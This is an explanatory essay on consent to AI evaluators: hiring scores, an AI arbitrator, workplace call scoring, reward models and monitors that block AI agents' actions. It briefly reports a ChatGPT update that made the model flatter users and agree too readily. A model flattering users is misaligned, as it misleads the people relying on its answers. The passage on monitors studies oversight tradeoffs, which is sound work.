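In January 2026, two California job applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI under an older law, arguing that its scores make it a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau. If they win, applicants could gain the right to see and dispute their scores, as people already can with their credit reports.

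### Consent as a continuing relation of trust

Kim and Routledge argue that a right to a later explanation is part of what makes the original consent adequate. They disagree with the seemingly plausible view that explanations and appeals, because they come after the decision, make up for weak consent without improving it.

On the usual account, a person agrees to something as it has been described to her, and the transaction is then complete. Kim and Routledge think this can't work for learned systems, because nobody can describe in advance everything a system will infer or every use a company will find for the data. So a company that asks for consent is also inviting the person to trust it with what it can't yet tell her, much as someone who makes a promise invites another person to rely on that promise. She needs evidence that the company will answer for what it does, and they think it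 provides that evidence by committing, when it asks for consent, to explain itself later.

Kim and Routledge distinguish two explanations that a company would owe. A remedial explanation is for people the system has harmed or wronged. They need to know what happened so that they can work out what the company should put right, and a proper apology includes an account of what went wrong. An updating explanation is for anyone whose data the company is still using, harmed or not. Kim and Routledge imagine a student who has used a job search engine for a year and then reads that such systems can discriminate. She has no proof that it has harmed her, and she can't find any without an update. She also needs new evidence to decide whether to keep trusting the company.

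For a model that takes a weighted sum, they suggest multiplying each weight by the person's own figure for that factor, then reporting the five or ten factors that contributed most to her result. The applicant who failed with 3.3 would learn that length contributed 1.0 and examples 0.8.

An obvious objection is that a later explanation can't inform earlier consent. If an applicant ticks the box in May and learns in June that the model penalises repeated words, she still didn't know it in May. Kim and Routledge can reply that the commitment she already had in May, rather than the June explanation, completes her consent. Similarly, someone who buys a used car with a warranty doesn't know which part will fail, but he knows at the time of sale who will pay for the repair.

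This is a good reply about facts that nobody knew in May, but it doesn't excuse an employer that already knew about the penalty, because the applicant could have used that fact to choose a recruiter. The employer must also be able to keep its promise to explain a score, which it can't do if it has no way of finding out what produced the score. Tests and counterfactuals let it promise a partial explanation. Unlike a warranty, which pays for repairs, an explanation doesn't give anyone the job, so the commitment would have to include an appeal that can change the result.

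Kim and Routledge also describe the readiness to explain as "unique" in giving people this assurance, but later allow that it may not be the only sign of a company's commitment. It probably isn't, since an employer could also earn trust by paying for outside audits or by publishing how often its reviewers overturn the model. Their argument therefore supports explanations as one safeguard among several. They explain well when it is reasonable to agree without knowing everything, but agreeing in this way is different from being informed, and an employer shouldn't describe it as informed consent.

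### When a model changes

Kim and Routledge borrow an example from medicine that is relevant to updates. A surgeon removes tissue with a patient's consent, and a researcher later wants to use it in a study that nobody could have described before the operation. Kim and Routledge think the patient should be able to veto the new use. By the same reasoning, an employer that keeps an applicant's recording should ask her again before scoring it for a different job, because she agreed to be scored only for the job she applied for.

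It is harder to say when a new version of the model requires new consent. Suppose the vendor releases one after an applicant has agreed but before the model has scored her. The employer could score 1,000 past answers with both versions. Perhaps each version passes 200 people, but only 140 are the same:

200 − 140 = 60 who would now fail, and 60 others who would now pass

The pass rate is still 20%, and the impact ratios might not change either, yet 60 of the 200 successful applicants would have lost their places. A reasonable applicant could want to know that, especially if most of the 60 had something in common. If 198 of the 200 were the same, asking everyone again would achieve very little.

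Applicants can also be asked for consent too often. Wright and colleagues cite research finding that reading the privacy disclosures people already receive would take each person hundreds of hours a year. An applicant who gets a new consent form every month will stop reading them. A workable rule would be to ask again if the update makes any statement in the notice false, or if tests find a change that could affect a reasonable person's choice. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use until the current applicants have their results.

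Explanations go out of date too. If the next version of the simple model gives only 0.1 for each minute of speech, the applicant who follows last year's advice and talks for six minutes will score 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.9 and fail by more than before. Employers should therefore put a version number and a date on everything they tell applicants about a model. New York's audits often lack them. Gerchick and colleagues found 2023 and 2024 editions of 13 reports, but without version numbers they struggled to tell whether changes in the results reflected changes in the tools.

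### A notice an employer could stand behind

The notice below is for a hotel chain that scores interview transcripts. Its details are invented, and an employer could use it only after running the tests and arranging the reviews it mentions.

> A model, version 4.2, will score a transcript of your answers for adaptability and teamwork. It does not receive your video, voice or name, but your words may reveal things about you. It learned from human ratings, and nobody knows everything that affects its scores. In October 2026 we tested 40 features. Below, we list the six that changed results, with pass rates by race, sex and age. You can choose a recruiter instead, with no penalty or delay. If we reject you, you can ask what changes would have raised your score, and you can request a review by a person who can reverse the decision. We will ask you again before scoring these answers for another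 job, or with a version that would change many results.

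## Consent to oversight by AI evaluators

The hotel chain's notice covers one assessment for one job, and the applicant can choose a recruiter instead. AI evaluators also settle disputes, score employees' work all year and check the behaviour of other AI systems. Most of the people affected by these uses have no chance to refuse, though some have a better chance than most job applicants.

### The AI arbitrator

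In arbitration, two sides who might otherwise go to court agree to accept the decision of a private judge, called an arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides consent to an AI system making a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

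This is probably the clearest case of real consent to an AI evaluator. The side bringing the claim pays $2,500, and the other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it declines, the AAA refunds the fee. If the parties had already agreed to any form of AAA arbitration, the case moves to the traditional process, so neither side loses the chance of a hearing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) points out that parties can also agree before any dispute arises. A small subcontractor that signed a large builder's standard contract may not have had much choice about agreeing in advance, although the rules seem to let it decline later.

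The system takes only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. It started with construction cases and now also takes commercial ones. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards (arbitrators' decisions) and refined it with expert input, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

Much more of the standard is written down here than in a job interview that assesses adaptability, because the parties have a contract and there is law on how to read it. But a contract that lets a builder charge extra for "unforeseeable" ground conditions doesn't settle whether a two-year-old soil report made wet clay foreseeable. How much weight the model gives such a report depends partly on what it learned from examples.

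An Italian prototype for rent disputes relied much more heavily on examples. For *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies*, Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022) invented 600 cases of business tenants who had lost income in the Covid lockdowns. They described each by 25 facts, such as the rent and the size of the loss, and asked 30 judges how far they would reduce the rent. A model trained on the 557 replies was wrong by about 11 percentage points on average, or roughly €600 a month on a rent of €5,600. Some of that error presumably comes from disagreement among the judges. The researchers wanted a learned model because a spreadsheet would have required experts to choose the rules in advance. Yet a weighted sum of the facts did about as well, so a landlord and tenant could have read the whole formula before agreeing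 to use it.

### What the human arbitrator checks

In an American Arbitration Association (AAA) case, the parties first check an AI system's summaries of their claims and evidence. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator, whom the system selects from the AAA's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see only the final award, not the analysis or the draft. They therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator rethought the case or signed the draft unchanged. The award is normally due within five business days after the parties' feedback stage ends, and after that the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

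Before using the system, each party ticks a box to accept the terms of use for the American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center™* (2025). The AAA warns users that the AI may produce incorrect or biased information and that nobody monitors its output in real time. But users must also promise not to "probe, circumvent, or reverse engineer" the system, which seems to rule out changing a submission and running it again to see what affects the result. The AAA offers a separate simulator that gives one party a non-binding result, and Quinn Emanuel reports that it uses the same analytical reasoning. A company that tries the simulator first will know more about what it is agreeing to than an opponent that doesn't.

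The rules in force on the day a case is filed govern it to the end, but they don't guarantee that the model version will stay the same. The AAA publishes release notes, so its updates aren't entirely unannounced.

A Quebec case suggests that the human's role is an essential part of what parties to an arbitration consent to. In 2026, Quebec's Superior Court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied on cases and legal writings that AI had invented. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court held that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide. On his blog, Barry Sookman (2026) connects the ruling with the maxim "he who decides must hear". The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it accepted that an award containing some false citations might survive.

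The parties in Quebec had not agreed to an AI draft. Parties to the AAA's arbitrations have agreed to one that a person reviews and validates, so an arbitrator who signed it without reading it would be doing something the parties had not authorised, even if the draft was correct.

So far there is little evidence of how well the system works. Quinn Emanuel reported that it had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree. The AAA advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same figures, from "early testing", in October 2025, before the launch, so they can't have come from decided cases. They also don't measure whether the awards were right.

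### Employees whose work is scored

Employees rarely get the choice that the AAA gives a building firm. Consider a call centre where a supervisor used to listen to five of each worker's calls a month, or 60 a year. The company then buys software that scores every call for courtesy and efficiency. A worker who takes 50 calls a day for 220 days now receives 11,000 scores a year. If the software wrongly marks 2% of her calls as rude, the number of wrong marks is:

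11,000 × 2% = 220

Each judgment may be too trivial for an employee to contest, but together they could cost her a bonus. She also never has a sensible point at which to decide whether to be assessed, because the assessment is part of every working day.

An update to the evaluator can change her standing overnight. If she has been averaging 82 and the new version scores similar calls at 76, her manager may conclude that she has become careless. She can't ask the company to compare the two versions if she doesn't know about the update.

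European regulators have doubts about consent given to employers, and these apply more strongly to the oversight of employees than to recruitment. An applicant who refuses loses one chance of a job, but an employee who refuses may lose her income. Legislators have mostly not relied on employees' consent. The Illinois notice rule and the EU's ban on most emotion recognition at work apply whether or not the employee agrees.

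In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can bargain over what the software records and how managers may use the scores. An individual call-centre worker has little power to do that, and she can't opt out of what the council accepts.

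Even a council represents only the staff. If the software rewards short calls, some of the harm will fall on customers with complicated problems, and nobody asks for their consent.

### AI systems that judge other AI systems

Some learned evaluators don't score people at all. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that a company can train the chatbot to give better ones. To build it, the company shows raters two answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores becomes a prediction:

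probability that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that raters will prefer A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the raters' actual choices more probable, so if they chose B, it narrows or reverses the gap between the scores. The chatbot then writes many new answers, most of which no person reads. The reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

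The raters' habits can therefore affect far more people than the raters ever meet. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to provide examples and comparisons for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and the contractors agreed with one another on somewhat less than three-quarters of comparisons. Users of the finished chatbot see answers shaped by training on a reward model's scores, but never the scores themselves.

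In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The company said that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. Nobody had listed flattery as an aim. Users had in a sense been voting on the standard, but they were reacting to single answers, and many would have rejected the standard if someone had described it to them. Their combined ratings, even if sincere, didn't amount to consent to the result.

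Companies can also start from written principles. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares two answers under a principle, such as choosing the less harmful one, and its choices help train the reward model. Anyone can read the principle, but people who accept it could still disagree about which answer is less harmful. If someone asks how many painkillers are dangerous, one answer might give the dose to help them avoid an accidental overdose, and another might withhold it and suggest a helpline. The language model chooses between them based on what it has learned, as a model does when it grades from a rubric.

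Other evaluators check AI systems in use. A company might have a monitor read each action that its AI agents are about to take for customers, such as sending an email or making a payment, and block the suspicious ones. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. The company can choose between two settings:

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 5 |
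| Harmless actions blocked | about 5,000 | about 10,000 |

A customer who wants her emails sent would probably choose the lenient setting. The people who receive them would probably choose the strict one, since they suffer if a fraudulent message gets through and lose little if a harmless one is late. The customer has at least ticked a box to use the product, but the recipients haven't agreed to anything. Her consent can't stand in for theirs because their interests conflict.

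### Why one person's refusal can't decide the matter

The AI arbitrator is like the job interview in most ways that matter to consent. The other cases raise the same problems with unwritten criteria and updates, but they differ in what there is to agree to and who is affected.

| | Job interview | Standing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten criteria | Yes | Yes |
| Silent updates | Possible, usually between hiring rounds | Possible at any time |
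| What a person could consent to | One score for one job | Thousands of small scores, or scores that aren't about her |
| Way out | A recruiter or another employer | Leaving the job or product, which may not end the effects |
| Others affected | Mainly other applicants | Customers, recipients of messages and the wider public |

An employer can honour an applicant's refusal of AI evaluation by sending her answers to a recruiter, without changing anyone else's assessment. A company can't exempt one customer from a monitor on its AI agents without affecting others, because everyone her agent writes to also loses the monitor's protection. If the company instead lets each recipient veto the monitor, a single refusal could remove it for everyone.

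Other kinds of oversight work the same way. An airline passenger depends on the examiner who licensed her pilot, but she can't insist on a different examiner without changing the flight for everybody on board. Few people think pilots' licences are illegitimate because no one asked each passenger. On this view, individual consent is the wrong test for standing oversight, which the community should authorise through institutions that answer to the people affected.

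A customer still has a claim over her own data, and a company may need her permission to have a monitor read her private messages. But she can't decide alone what standard the monitor uses to judge actions that affect other people.

Companies might reply that people consent by continuing to use the product. The AAA's terms of use, for example, treat continued use after a change as acceptance. Political philosophers have long debated whether people similarly consent to a government by staying in the country. David Hume objected in 1748 that such people are like a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A chatbot's user can usually leave more easily, but someone who receives messages from other people's AI agents has no account to close.

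### Authority and public reasons

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that collective authorisation would require explanation. On his account, having authority over people depends partly on their knowing, or reasonably believing, that the authority is proper, and they can't know this about a power that operates without explanation. Whoever holds such power therefore owes explanations to the same people who are owed legitimate government, which means primarily the political community, not only the person a decision affects.

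Lazar requires those who exercise power to be able, in general, to give the community explanations or the materials to construct them, though not for every decision. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), he wants the community to be able to judge whether the training data were suitable evidence, whether the process is robust, and whether it makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

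A company could partly do this for a reward model by publishing how it chose its raters and what it told them, then testing how often the preferred answer changes when someone rewords both answers without altering their meaning. The demand for right reasons is harder to meet, because tests can reveal a wrong reason such as flattery but can't rule out others.

It is also debatable which companies the argument covers. Lazar writes about computational systems that govern people, including private ones that police online behaviour or determine what information people can reach. A chatbot that millions of people consult about news and medicine could plausibly count. A hotel's booking assistant probably doesn't govern anybody, and ordinary consumer law may be enough for it.

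Companies have occasionally asked the public what principles an AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. This was closer to collective authorisation than ticking a box is, though most people such a chatbot might affect had no vote. The participants voted on written principles, and the model still had to learn how to apply them.

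### When the public doesn't know the criteria either

The most serious objection is that a legislature authorising a reward model knows no more about its unwritten criteria than a user who ticks a box. If ignorance undermines the user's consent, it is hard to see how the agreement of millions of equally ignorant people, or of their representatives, could be any better.

The best reply is that institutions can keep acting after they consent, whereas an applicant decides once, with the information she has that day. A regulator can require outside tests before release and after each update. It can forbid particular effects without knowing what causes them, and order a company to withdraw a model that fails. Medicines regulators already treat drugs such as lithium this way, watching for side effects and revoking approval if necessary. A community that keeps these powers can reasonably authorise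 an evaluator for the time being, without claiming to know everything the evaluator rewards.

The reply depends on someone using the powers. When a ChatGPT update made the model flatter users, OpenAI, rather than a regulator, withdrew it. This shows that a company can replace a faulty model within days, but OpenAI had not been testing specifically for flattery before the release. New York City had the power to enforce its law on hiring audits but barely used it for two years. Replacing an evaluator also requires a better one, which may not exist if models from different companies make the same mistakes.

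Collective authorisation can also fail a minority. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of most users' messages but 4% of those from speakers of a certain dialect, who send 3% of all messages. The overall rate is:

97% × 1% + 3% × 4% = 1.09%

A regulator that saw only this figure would notice almost nothing, and the majority might vote to keep the monitor even after seeing all the figures. Individual consent would at least have let each speaker of the dialect refuse. If the community takes that power away, it owes them something in exchange, such as a maximum error rate for each group, which the majority can't vote to raise, and a regulator that must investigate their complaints.
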